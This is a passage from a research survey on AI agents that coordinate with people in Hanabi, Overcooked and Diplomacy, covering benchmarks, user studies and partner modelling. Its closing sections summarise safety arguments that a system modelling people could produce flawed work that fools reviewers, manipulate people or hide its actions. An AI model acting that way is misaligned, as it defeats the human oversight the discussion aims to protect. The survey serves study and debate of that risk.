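All three expert reviewers chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another, who had seen different games, found it very weak. One expert thought Diplodocus-High was good at signalling and forming alliances, but noticed that it kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had turned it down. It had learned from human data how people propose alliances,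 but was less good at judging whether a particular person wanted one.

### Regularised agents and human partners in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues combined all three uses of human data in a Hanabi agent called piKL3. They first built a better model of people. Starting from the clone, they generated 250,000 games with piKL search at several values of λ, then trained a new network to imitate the players in those games. Two copies of this network playing together averaged between 21.8 and 22.7 points, depending on λ, so it could model stronger players than the original clone could.

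Next, they trained a best response to this model, with a small penalty (λ = 0.1) for moves that people seldom make. The penalty mostly matters when two moves are almost equally good. For example, the agent will prefer a move that people make 0.5% of the time over one they make 50% of the time only if the rarer move is worth about 0.46 points more. This discourages the agent from relying on strange moves that happen to work with the model.

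During real games, piKL3 also searches ahead before each move. A strong penalty keeps it close to the policy it has already learned, so the search mainly prevents disastrous moves. In a position unlike those it trained on, a short search can often show that a move would lose the game.

Fifty-six people, from newcomers to experts, tested the agent. Each played in random order with piKL3, with a simple best response to the clone, and with a human expert who had more than 500 hours of experience. To make the agents harder to identify, usernames were random and the agents paused before moving. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

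| Testers | With a human expert | With best response to clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The other two testers were newcomers, who averaged 10 with piKL3 and scored zero in their other games. Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts as partners for this group. The size of this lead is uncertain because the standard errors are 1.3 to 1.5 points. The experts were also not at their best, since people at that level mostly play with partners they know.

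The difference between the two agents is far from significant. piKL3 scored about 25 more points over the 56 games, and 20 of those points came from the two newcomers. Beginners and intermediate players did slightly better with the simple best response.

Expert testers did much better with human experts than with either agent. Experts tend to follow a few published sets of conventions, which other experts recognise quickly. The training games came from a website that fewer experts use. An agent trained on human games therefore learns the conventions of the people in its data, and other people may use different ones.

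In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and had a perfect score in 32% of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the simple best response. Hu and colleagues report p = 0.097 for the difference in average score and p = 0.058 for perfect games. These values match one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. There were also too few games to determine which of the three steps helped.

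### How much does human data add?

These experiments don't measure how much human data added, because they include no agent trained without it. Hu and colleagues left such agents out because they thought the comparison would be unfair. The best agents trained without human data score about 16 points with a clone much like the one Hu and colleagues used, while Hu and colleagues' own agents score about 23 with partner models. The real advantage is probably smaller than this gap, because their agents had trained with those same partner models. Both of their agents averaged around 17 with the 56 testers. The Other-Play bot's 15.75 with club members is not comparable, because the players were different and the scoring was more generous.

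A better comparison comes from Diplomacy, where the agents Diplodocus and DORA used the same network design and very similar training. The main difference was that Diplodocus also used a policy cloned from people. It scored about twice as much as DORA in the tournament with human players.

Such a policy takes many games to learn. Hu and colleagues name this as the main limitation of piKL3, and the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a Hanabi benchmark, calls for methods that make better use of limited human data. Lerer and Peysakhovich had already proposed one such method. They train an agent by self-play but also reward it for matching a small sample of moves from the group it will join. The sample only has to make self-play more likely to settle on the group's convention, not teach the agent the whole game. The method works best if the group has a single convention, and Hu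 and colleagues doubt that it could represent players of very different skill.

### Language as a convention

Language is the clearest example of a convention that an agent can't learn from the rules of a game. If two copies of an agent could exchange messages freely, they might develop a code that worked well for them, but Bakhtin and colleagues argue that it would almost certainly not be English. The reward doesn't favour English over any other code with the same capacity.

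Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the version of Diplomacy in which players exchange private messages. It uses a language model trained on human text and on messages from human games. A planning method from the piKL family chooses Cicero's moves and predicts the other players' moves, and the language model writes messages to fit the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. Language alone can't explain this result, because Cicero also planned with a policy learned from human moves.

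Written language can also help people and agents agree on a convention. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes Hanabi agents trained to follow a written instruction. Different instructions produced two strategies that people commonly use. People coordinated much better with an agent when they knew the instruction it had trained with, because they could read the convention beforehand instead of having to guess it.

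### Language models as partners

Large language models learn from human text, including explanations of games and of how people play them. A model can therefore play a game without training for it specifically, and may already have learned some human conventions.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi with two to five players. Models trained to reason step by step generally scored above 13 points, and the others below 10. The best averaged about 15 to 18, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. These scores are generous because teams kept their points after losing all their lives. The leading models, such as o3 and Grok-3-mini, date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

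When two different models played together, their score reliably fell between the scores each got with its own copies. Separately trained SAD agents, by contrast, had scored far lower with each other than with their own copies. The models may have learned the same human conventions from text. They may also have relied mainly on the literal content of hints, as level 1 of off-belief learning does, and so had few conventions that could conflict.

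Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used simpler games to look for the causes of failure. In one, the cat-and-dog game, paying to show Bob the animal guarantees 5 points, while using the light as a code can win or lose 10. The researchers told the models to maximise their score with partners that had been developed independently.

The models often chose a code anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that neither code was better but still used the light to avoid paying. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, then took the opposite meaning as natural. Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs that could play both roles. A program paired with itself averaged 9.75 points across the five models tested, while programs by different models averaged −0.51 together, about what Bob would earn by guessing.

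Many programs based their codes on the order of the options, which works only if everyone uses the same order. Some put "light on" first, while others put "light off" first, treating off as 0 and on as 1. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German.

In other games, names provided a useful focal point. One was a version of Tiny Hanabi with two codes worth 10 points each and a safe choice worth 8. An agent that knows only the rewards would have to take the safe choice. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because most of them independently matched the first card with the first action. Schelling's respondents coordinated in the same way when they wrote A, B and C in alphabetical order.

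The models also did well in a hinting game that Ma and colleagues had designed to study the meaning of actions. One player knows which of a partner's cards is the target and shows a card from their own hand as a clue. A player whose target was the blue card would presumably show a blue clue if they had one, so a different clue suggests a different target. Models that chose their moves directly did about as well as people had in earlier tests, and used the same kinds of reasoning. Programs written by the models did poorly because they relied on things like the position of a card in the hand.

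Knowing human conventions can cause a clash if only one player applies them. In a small version of Hanabi, a common failure began when the player receiving a hint assumed the "Good Touch Principle" and the player giving the hint did not. Under this human convention, every card someone hints at will eventually be played. Both models may well have come across the convention in text, but a model can't learn from that text whether its current partner is using it.

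More capable models are not reliably better at this. In the cat-and-dog game, Claude Opus 5 never showed Bob the animal when set to reason briefly, but showed it 74% of the time when set to reason at length. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely showed it at any setting, and did so less often than the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86 with more reasoning, because it became more likely to assume that its partner shared its code.

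Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions. In a test with four models, every pair now earned the guaranteed 5 points in the cat-and-dog game. The rule works much like an agreement between developers to train their agents by Other-Play. The study did not test whether the rule would help a model play with a person who had never seen it.

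The rule also stopped models from forming useful conventions. In a similar game with ten rounds, the players could learn a code from their early results. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points without the rule, but scored 50 with it because they took the safe option in every round.

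## How can one tell whether an agent works well with people?

Researchers have tested many of these agents mainly with other programs, because programs can play thousands of games overnight, while studies with people are slower and more expensive. The usual tests are cross-play and games with a human proxy. Simmons and colleagues note that cross-play is the standard substitute for human partners but researchers rarely check how well its rankings predict coordination with people.

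### What cross-play can show

A score that is much lower in cross-play than in self-play points to clashing conventions or unfamiliar positions. Two agents trained separately by the same program for the same reward are about as similar as partners who have never played together can be. If they fail to coordinate, a person will probably have trouble with either of them.

A low cross-play score is a warning, but developers can't tell from it whether an agent will do badly with people, because the agent's arbitrary choice may happen to suit them. In the numbered version of the lever game, an agent that settled on lever number 1 would still do badly with agents from other runs, but it would do well with people if most of them chose that lever.

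A high cross-play score shows only that separate runs agree. The Hanabi self-play bot, for example, played well with bots from other runs of the same training but badly with people. Self-play and cross-play scores can also be close because all the agents are bad. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) included a bot that makes random legal moves. It averaged 1.2 points with a copy of itself and 1.6 with other programs, so its score hardly depended on its partner.

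An average can also hide large differences between pairs. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values. In one version of their training program, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. If every agent plays every other, those three take part in 18 of the 28 pairings and pull down the method's average. Wolski and colleagues therefore used each agent in only one pairing when they calculated the uncertainty of an average.

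People may give an agent low ratings as a teammate even if it scores well with programs built by unrelated methods. In the 2025 study, the two agents that did best with such programs came from Other-Play and from a method similar to Fictitious Co-Play. They averaged about 16 points with those programs, but people rated them low as teammates. Off-belief agents averaged 12.5 to 14.8 points with the same programs and received some of the highest ratings from people.

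Excluding the random bot, the correlation between people's ratings of the bots and the bots' scores with unrelated programs was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between ratings and the bots' scores with agents trained by the same method was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in ratings. The study collected ratings from 241 people, but the first correlation covers only seven bots and the second only five, so a different selection of bots could change both.

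### A shared human proxy for Hanabi

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* gives researchers a common set of human proxies. Its developers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, where players follow the H-Group's conventions. They cloned policies from these games, but the clones often failed when playing with copies of themselves. The two clones for two-player games scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the two for three-player games scored zero in 76% and 66%.

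The developers then improved the clones through self-play with human regularisation. This training minimises

(1 − λ) · L + λ · KL(τ‖π),

where L is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, τ is the clone, π is the proxy and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large when the proxy seldom makes a move that the clone makes often. (In piKL the divergence runs the other way, so it mainly penalises moves that the clone seldom makes.) The four finished proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games with their own copies. They averaged about 23 points with two players and 21 with three.

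To check that the proxies still played like people, the developers compared them with games kept out of training. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of people's moves, slightly fewer than the clones did. They also gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. The developers acknowledge that the most important check is still missing, which is to have people play with the proxies and compare this with play between people.

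Entrants may use only 3,079 human games, about 2% of the collection. The proxies stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train an agent with them. Each team registers its experiment in advance and then gets a single run of 1,000 games. The first results were:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not entered |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
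| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by regularised self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with a description of the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-belief learning led the two-player test without using any human games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, led the three-player test by 0.6 points, but it played only 100 games, so this is weak evidence that it is better. A best response to a clone trained on the entire collection of human games averaged 22.59 with two players and 18.80 with three. The entrants that used human games probably scored lower because they had so few games to learn from.

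An optional second task is to predict people's moves in unseen games. Among the two-player entrants, the plain clone predicted best but had the lowest score as a partner. The best response to a clone scored second-highest as a partner but was one of the worst at predicting. Measuring how well an agent predicts human moves therefore cannot replace testing how well it plays.

An agent's score also depends on which proxy it plays with. The level 4 agent from off-belief learning averaged only 16.76 with an earlier clone, which was trained on games from another website. The new proxies are stronger players and may follow different conventions, so neither figure is a good estimate of how the agent would score with people in general.

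The released games are also unusually successful. The two-player games average 23.4 points and none scored below 13, while the hanab.live games that Fukushima and Puphal analysed averaged 18.5. Bard and colleagues noticed that people often abandon online games once a perfect score is out of reach, which also biases the records. An agent that learns from such records has few examples of what people do after things go wrong.

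### Which conventions a clone keeps

Fukushima and Puphal tested whether cloning preserves individual human conventions. They trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's released games and measured its convention gap, which is how much less often its plays failed than would be expected from the literal content of the hints. The clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so they paired it with a level 5 off-belief learning agent for 500 games and counted only the clone's plays.

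| Type of play | People's gap (points) | Clone's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newest card, right after a colour hint to it | 51 to 52 | 59.9 |
| Any card, right after a colour hint to a different card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| Any card, right after a rank hint to a different card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted at | 48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted at | 43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone kept the common convention of playing a card when the partner points out its colour, but lost indirect conventions such as the finesse. It still played cards that no hint had touched, but when the unhinted card was its newest, the play failed 95.5% of the time.

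Fukushima and Puphal also trained a second clone on the same number of level 5's own games. This clone kept most of level 5's pattern of conventions, so limited data doesn't prevent cloning altogether. The human clone lost the conventions that were rare in its training games, such as playing cards without hints, which made up less than 2% of the total.

The choice of partner may have exaggerated the loss. Level 5 seldom uses the finesse, a hint at one card meant to get another played. A clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would misread level 5's hints, and so might a person. The clone of level 5 did better with the same partner, but it had never learned to expect a finesse. A fairer test would pair the human clone with people who use the finesse.

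Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's official proxies, which learned from far more games and then improved through self-play. Their clones of level 5 became more accurate with more data, so the official proxies may have kept some of the rare conventions. Until somebody checks, a high score with these proxies is weak evidence that an agent can handle a finesse.

A clone also doesn't learn from its partner as a person does. The challenge's proxies remember the current game and can react to an unexpected move, but they start the next game with the same policy. As in Overcooked, tests with a fixed proxy can therefore underrate an agent whose habits people would learn to work around. Because a proxy never gives up, these tests can also overrate an agent that people find frustrating.

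### Twenty-nine people and two Hanabi partners

In their 2021 study, Siu and colleagues compared the Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on common human conventions. When each agent played with a copy of itself, SmartBot averaged 23.0 points and Other-Play averaged 24.1. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it, because its training was designed for unfamiliar partners.

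The 29 participants first played a practice game, then three games with each of two agents. They did not know which agent was which, and the researchers varied the order. Participants rated the agent and the team after every game and compared the two agents at the end. Sessions lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = .709). But when participants compared the two agents directly, they preferred SmartBot and trusted it more. They also found it easier to understand, more reliable and the better player, and felt that it understood them better. All these differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Only the ratings of mental workload did not clearly differ, and comments suggest that some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had stopped trying to work with it.

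The agents may not have been equally good, even though the study found no significant difference between them. Each agent played 87 games. If scores varied as much as in the earlier trial with board-game club members, a study of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.3 points, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

People's preferences did not simply follow their own scores either. Three participants each scored 24 in a game with Other-Play, yet all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

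### How a partner can score well and still be unpopular

A team's score doesn't show how much work each player did. A person may reach a good score by working around a partner that ignores their hints. One participant complained that Other-Play threw away the information they had given it, and saw no point in continuing. By contrast, people can usually tell why SmartBot has given a hint, because it follows conventions that many players use.

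A few strange moves can also damage an agent's reputation. In the 2025 follow-up, each person played four games with each of two bots and could press a button when the bot made a questionable move. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% came after the bot played a card that could not fit, given the information the bot already had. When the bots played one another, such plays made up at most about 1% of moves.

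An agent trained only on the score has little reason to avoid these moves. Losing a first or second life doesn't lower the score, so the agent may make a move that loses a life, which a person would see as a blunder. The follow-up found a correlation of only 0.20 between a team's score and the person's rating of the bot as a teammate, again excluding the random bot.

People don't always prefer hand-written rules to a learned policy. In the follow-up, the off-belief agents were among the best-rated partners, and SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings. In the 2021 study, however, participants clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play. Most participants in the follow-up came from a general pool, so more of them may have been beginners, who had also rated the two agents similarly in 2021.

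The agent that scores highest with people can also be the one they prefer. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three learned agents. One agent averaged 476 points, compared with 370 and 356 for the others, and 48 people ranked it first.

### What distorts studies with people

People's ratings of an agent can depend on how experienced they are at the game. The 2021 study had 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced and 10 who did not. The two groups rated SmartBot similarly, but the experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the others did, especially on teamwork and how comfortable they felt playing with it. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. A study of beginners alone would have missed most of this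 dissatisfaction.

Participants also learn during a session. Scores in the 2021 study were higher in the second set of three games than in the first (p = .009). Varying the order of the agents prevents this from favouring one of them on average, but people still bring habits from their first partner to the second. The follow-up left out the first of each person's four games with a bot, which gives people time to learn the controls but also discards the game in which they first met the bot.

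Most studies are too short to show what people could learn with practice. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), for example, each person played with three agents, for four minutes apiece. Siu and colleagues point out that Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards. A test with strangers who can't do either is harder than ordinary play, and an agent that does badly in such a test might still become a good regular partner.

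Larger collections of games have a different problem if a few people play most of them. In the human-AI games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays, and the median participant played two games. An average over all plays mostly reflects those two people, so Fukushima and colleagues also calculated one that weights every participant equally.

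People may treat a partner differently if they know it is a machine. The participants in both studies by Siu and colleagues knew that all their partners were bots, so their ratings don't show how they would have rated a human partner. Hiding the partner's identity only partly solves this, because people still guess whether it is a machine. Fukushima and colleagues cite an earlier Hanabi study in which 41% of people thought one agent was human and 24% thought another was. A blind test is best for measuring how well an agent coordinates, but a test in which people know their partner is a machine is closer to how they will use it.

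### Tests that would support the claim

A developer who claims that an agent works well with people should first say which people, and after how much practice. Cross-play can then eliminate weak candidates with little effort. The developer should train several agents by the same method and report the score of every pair alongside the self-play scores. Testing the agents with partners built by other methods would also show whether they coordinate only with agents trained the same way.

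The agents that remain should play with several human proxies, cloned from different groups of players. The developer should check which conventions each proxy has kept, since rare ones have little effect on an average score. The partner's policy should also change during some of these games, a change that a fixed proxy can't imitate by itself. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* includes a test that switches the partner's policy halfway through.

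Only games with people can show that an agent works well with them. A study should include both beginners and experienced players, and each person should play enough games to distinguish the first meeting from later ones. Using the same decks or kitchens for every agent would reduce the effect of luck. Without matched decks, a study would need about 110 games with each agent to detect a two-point difference in Hanabi, even if every game involved a different person. The study should also test several agents from each training method.

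People should also play with a good hand-written program and with other people, to show how hard the game is for them. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a Hanabi study of this kind, in which 94 participants played two games each with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. Researchers should record scores, preferences and questionable moves separately, because people might refuse to play again with a partner even if they scored well together.

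Researchers should put the same agents through all these tests to see whether the tests without people predict the results with people. Simmons and colleagues plan to check this for cross-play in their spacecraft game. Each participant will also play alone, so that the researchers can compare how the person does with each agent to how they do without one.

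## Does human-free training leave an agent without a model of people?

One common explanation for a self-play agent's low scores with people is that it has no human model, meaning that nothing in it, learned or built in, predicts what people will do. These scores measure how well the agent plays with people, not what it has learned about them. Having no human model could mean that the agent predicts people badly, that it holds no information about them, or that it could not acquire any. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing the agent's predictions with recorded human moves, but they have to examine its network to test the second and follow its play with one partner over time to test the third.

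### How well self-play agents predict people

Carroll and colleagues tested how well policies predicted people's actions in the Overcooked games from their user study. At each step, they took the probability p that a policy gave to the person's action, then averaged −log p over all steps. Lower values are better, and a policy that gave all six actions the same probability would score about 1.79. The cloned policies predicted people reasonably well, while the self-play and population-trained policies predicted them poorly.

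This measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. Carroll and colleagues counted any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which mostly helped the self-play and population-trained policies because they were most often confident and wrong. Suppose a person goes round Coordination Ring clockwise half the time, and a self-play policy chooses clockwise with probability 0.999. The policy is right half the time, but its average loss is about 3.5, nearly twice that of a uniform guess. An agent can therefore have a high loss just because it has committed to one of several reasonable actions.

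Carroll and colleagues argue that self-play agents in effect use themselves as a model of the person, and that this bad model explains their poor scores. But the self-play network only chooses the agent's own actions. The researchers used it to predict the person's actions by checking what the agent would do in the person's place. They found that people act differently, which could well cause collisions, but this doesn't show what information the agent holds.

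An agent can also benefit from a human model that doesn't predict people accurately. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a clone that predicted real participants much less accurately than it predicted the human proxy, yet the agent still played better with people.

DORA, the Diplomacy agent that learned from scratch, does explicitly predict other players' moves, because it calculates a policy for all seven players on every turn. Bakhtin and colleagues tested its policy network with search switched off and found that it moved away from human play during training. DNVI's network did too, although it had started from human play. Diplodocus-High stayed accurate at predicting human moves, and its score against six human-like search agents rose considerably over the same training. An agent can therefore become stronger without becoming worse at predicting people. DNVI's decline also shows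 that self-play can remove human habits from an agent's choice of moves, though traces of them may remain elsewhere in its network.

### Good moves can match by coincidence

DORA still predicted 29.1% of human orders in the comparison by Jacob and colleagues. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. DORA had never seen a human game, but some orders are good whoever gives them. A person and a program will both tend to move into an undefended supply centre.

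In many chess positions, a strong engine and a competent person choose the same move. For example, if a player leaves the queen where the opponent can capture it without losing anything in return, both will usually take it. Their agreement shows that the person played well, but not whether the engine has a model of people.

Engines match human moves by coincidence only some of the time, however. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) that Maia, a chess program trained on human games, matched people's moves much more often than existing engines did. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* says those engines did not predict human moves very well. Even a good human model cannot match every move, because people choose different moves in the same position. The strongest Maia program matched only about half the moves of players at its own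 level.

Predicting how play changes with skill is a harder test of a human model. An engine that only looks for the best move picks the same move for a beginner and an expert, so it cannot predict where they will differ. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) combines Maia's separate versions, using the one closest to each player's rating. *Maia-2* (2024) uses a single model for all levels and also checks how coherent its predictions are from one level to the next.

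McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a model to predict when a person was about to make a serious mistake. A strong engine can identify the moves that would be mistakes, but it can't work out from its knowledge of good play which of them people find tempting. Good play also doesn't determine how long people think or when they resign. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* presents an engine that models both and reports no earlier chess engine that did so.

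Coordination games often have several equally good actions, so whether a self-play agent matches people may depend on luck. If most people pull lever number 1 in the numbered lever game, an agent that happened to settle on that lever would match most of them. An agent that settled on another full-value lever would match hardly anyone, though both would have learned equally little about people.

### What an agent stores about its partner

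An agent can also play badly with people for reasons unrelated to what it knows about them. Gessler and colleagues doubled their agents' cross-play score in Coordination Ring by training them from more varied starting positions, which contained no human data. An agent might have accurate information about its partner and still not have learned what to do in an unfamiliar position.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for such information directly. They trained Overcooked agents with artificial partners that differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agents had a memory that their networks updated at every step, and they could decide which of the two jobs the partner did. They earned reward only for cooking and serving soup, not for predicting anything about the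 partner.

Once the agent was trained, the researchers tried to predict each partner's speed from the agent's memory with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the memory's values. At the start of a game, the probe did no better than one trained on random data. It became more accurate as the game went on, so the agent's memory had picked up information about its partner.

The probe worked best on agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs. It worked worst on agents that had trained with those same varied partners but couldn't assign jobs, and so had less use for knowing a partner's speed. But it also recovered some information about speed from agents that had trained with only one partner and had no reason to track it. An agent's memory of how full the pot is, for example, may incidentally reveal the partner's speed. The probe result therefore doesn't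 prove that an agent uses the information.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence of that. Agents trained with varied partners tended to give each partner the job it did faster. Halfway through a game in another test, the researchers replaced a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients with one that was fast at serving. The agent moved the new partner mostly to serving, and soup production recovered. Its training had included sudden changes like this.

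Mon-Williams and colleagues found that training with varied partners helped even agents that could not see their partners. These agents observed only the square they stood on, the direction they faced and what they were holding. With new partners of varying reliability, they delivered 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for similar agents that had trained with a single partner. Agents without a memory delivered 1.08, but an agent that can't see the kitchen also needs memory to find its way around. As in Fictitious Co-Play, the varied partners may also have helped by creating more varied situations.

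Human-free training can therefore produce an agent that stores and uses information about its partner, but this is much less than a model of people. The agent learned to estimate only its partner's speed, and all its partners were programs. It starts a game with no information about how people usually behave. Plain self-play gives an agent even less reason to store anything about its partner, because every copy is equally fast and follows the same policy.

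### Learning a partner's habits during play

A self-play agent can clearly learn about people if it is trained further on human data. Carroll and colleagues' human-aware agent did so when it moved from self-play to practice with a model trained to imitate people. It is less clear whether an agent can learn about a new partner during play, while its network stays fixed.

Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents could not do this because their networks had no memory. They chose each action from the current state of the kitchen alone, so a partner's earlier moves affected that choice only if those moves had changed something in the kitchen, such as by leaving an onion on a counter. The human-aware agent had the same kind of network and the same limitation, so the cause was the network's design rather than the lack of human data.

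An agent with a memory can sometimes identify a partner's habits quickly. Suppose it has practised with two codes that are equally common. A partner using the first code makes a certain move 90% of the time, while a partner using the second makes it 10% of the time. Once the agent has seen that move, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the first code, and after a second such move they are 81 to 1. But the agent is only choosing between codes it already has. If it has never practised with the partner's code, it needs some way to work out a new one.

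In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to learn from earlier games with the same partner. They first trained 36 pairs of agents in Overcooked. One member of each pair had a private reward, as in hidden-utility self-play, and the other learned the best response to that partner. A transformer, the type of network used in large language models, then learned to predict the best-response agent's action from the current situation and a record of up to five games with the same partner. The situations did not continue the recorded games, so the network had to work out the partner's habits and could not just copy the next move.

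The agent, called CooT, starts an empty record with each new partner, adds each game as it finishes, and drops the oldest once the record is full. Its network never changes. Wang and colleagues tested it for 50 consecutive games with each of 10 to 15 simulated partners, and it improved over roughly the first 15 games. Across five kitchens, CooT averaged 57% of the score of an agent trained specifically for each partner, while an agent trained by hidden-utility self-play averaged 44%. CooT had no advantage in the ordinary Coordination Ring (47% against 49%), but it led 50% to 33% in a version with several recipes.

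CooT also adapted when its partner was replaced by one with different habits, taking one to six games to reach its usual score with the new partner. Ordinary reinforcement learning was much too slow for this. When the hidden-utility agent kept updating its network during the test, its average score rose only from 56.2 to 56.3. An agent therefore has to be trained beforehand if it is to learn from a few games.

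Thirty-six people then played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53.0 with the next best agent, though the margins of error (9.5 and 5.1) are large compared with the difference. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. They rated its ability to adapt, the feature that was supposed to set it apart, only slightly higher than the runner-up's (3.1 compared with 2.9).

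An average over eight rounds also combines what CooT learned about the person with what the person learned about CooT. Erasing CooT's record after every round for half the participants would separate the two effects. The simulated results are clearer evidence that an agent trained without human games can learn a partner's habits, but the same procedure produced those simulated partners and the ones CooT trained with. A person may have habits that no combination of the private rewards would produce.

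### The case for systems without human models

Some AI safety researchers think it could be useful for an advanced system to know little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant argue this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which is about artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Their term "human model" includes models of what people want or approve of, as well as models of what people do.

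Their main concern is that people will find it harder to check the work of a system that models them. They imagine asking a system to design public transport for a new city and then reviewing the design. If the system knows only about transport, a design that looks good is probably good. If it also knows what reviewers tend to approve, it may produce a design with flaws they will miss.

To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose half of all designs are flawed, and reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of flawed ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of the reviewers raises the approval rate for flawed designs to 60%, that chance falls to 60%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

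Removing the human model wouldn't completely solve this problem. If developers keep rejecting and modifying designs until they like the result, they may still select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people review a design, while a system with a human model can aim for approval throughout its work.

They also argue that a good psychological model makes it easier for a system to manipulate people, hide what it is doing or find security loopholes that people have overlooked. Programming errors could also be more dangerous in a system built to satisfy human preferences. If a mistake reversed the sign of its objective, it might work against those preferences, whereas a system built to solve puzzles would only fail at puzzles. They add that a very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

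Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider these arguments decisive, and they describe serious difficulties with leaving people out. Developers would have to specify a useful task completely, without relying on the system to work out what they meant, and written objectives usually omit things people care about. Many tasks also reveal something about people. A transport network has to suit its passengers, and even a set of puzzles reflects the interests of whoever wrote them.

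In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Garrabrant discusses the proposal with Rohin Shah, who co-authored the Overcooked study with Carroll. Shah agrees that a system that models people is closer to one that manipulates them. His main objection is that people may need to oversee how a system reasons as well as what it produces, and their feedback on its reasoning would teach it about them. Giving up that oversight could reduce safety more than avoiding a human model would improve it.

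Garrabrant is more pessimistic about oversight. He thinks researchers might eventually learn to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people, but doubts they could tell whether a system that reasons about people is helping or manipulating them. Shah expects the task to matter more than the training method. A system for physics or engineering needs to know far less about people than one for sales and marketing, and he favours steering development towards tasks like physics and engineering. He also thinks advanced AI is unlikely to go well with very little human modelling, so he would put more work into oversight. Garrabrant wants more work on systems without human models because so few researchers study them.

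### What the games can and cannot test

Self-play agents in Hanabi and Overcooked were often hard for people to work with, but agents trained with varied partners did much better without any human data. This is some evidence that lacking a model of people is not always a serious obstacle, at least when all the players can see the whole kitchen and the goal is fixed.

There is less evidence on instructing such agents. The agent that put onions in people's tomato soup is a small example of the difficulty Kumar and Garrabrant describe, because its written reward left out what those people wanted. People can also find agents trained without human data hard to understand, as Siu and colleagues' participants did with the Other-Play agent.

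Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in computer-generated environments is much less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human text and video. DORA's poor predictions fit this, since it learned entirely from simulated games. But in work by Mon-Williams and colleagues, agents stored more about their partners when they could influence what those partners did. If the same is true with people, a system with a memory could begin to learn about its users once it works with them, even if its training data contained nothing about people. To prevent this, developers would have to restrict the system's tasks and contacts as well as its training data.

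An agent can also influence people without a model of them. The self-play agents in Coordination Ring changed which way people walked simply by keeping to their own route until the people gave way.

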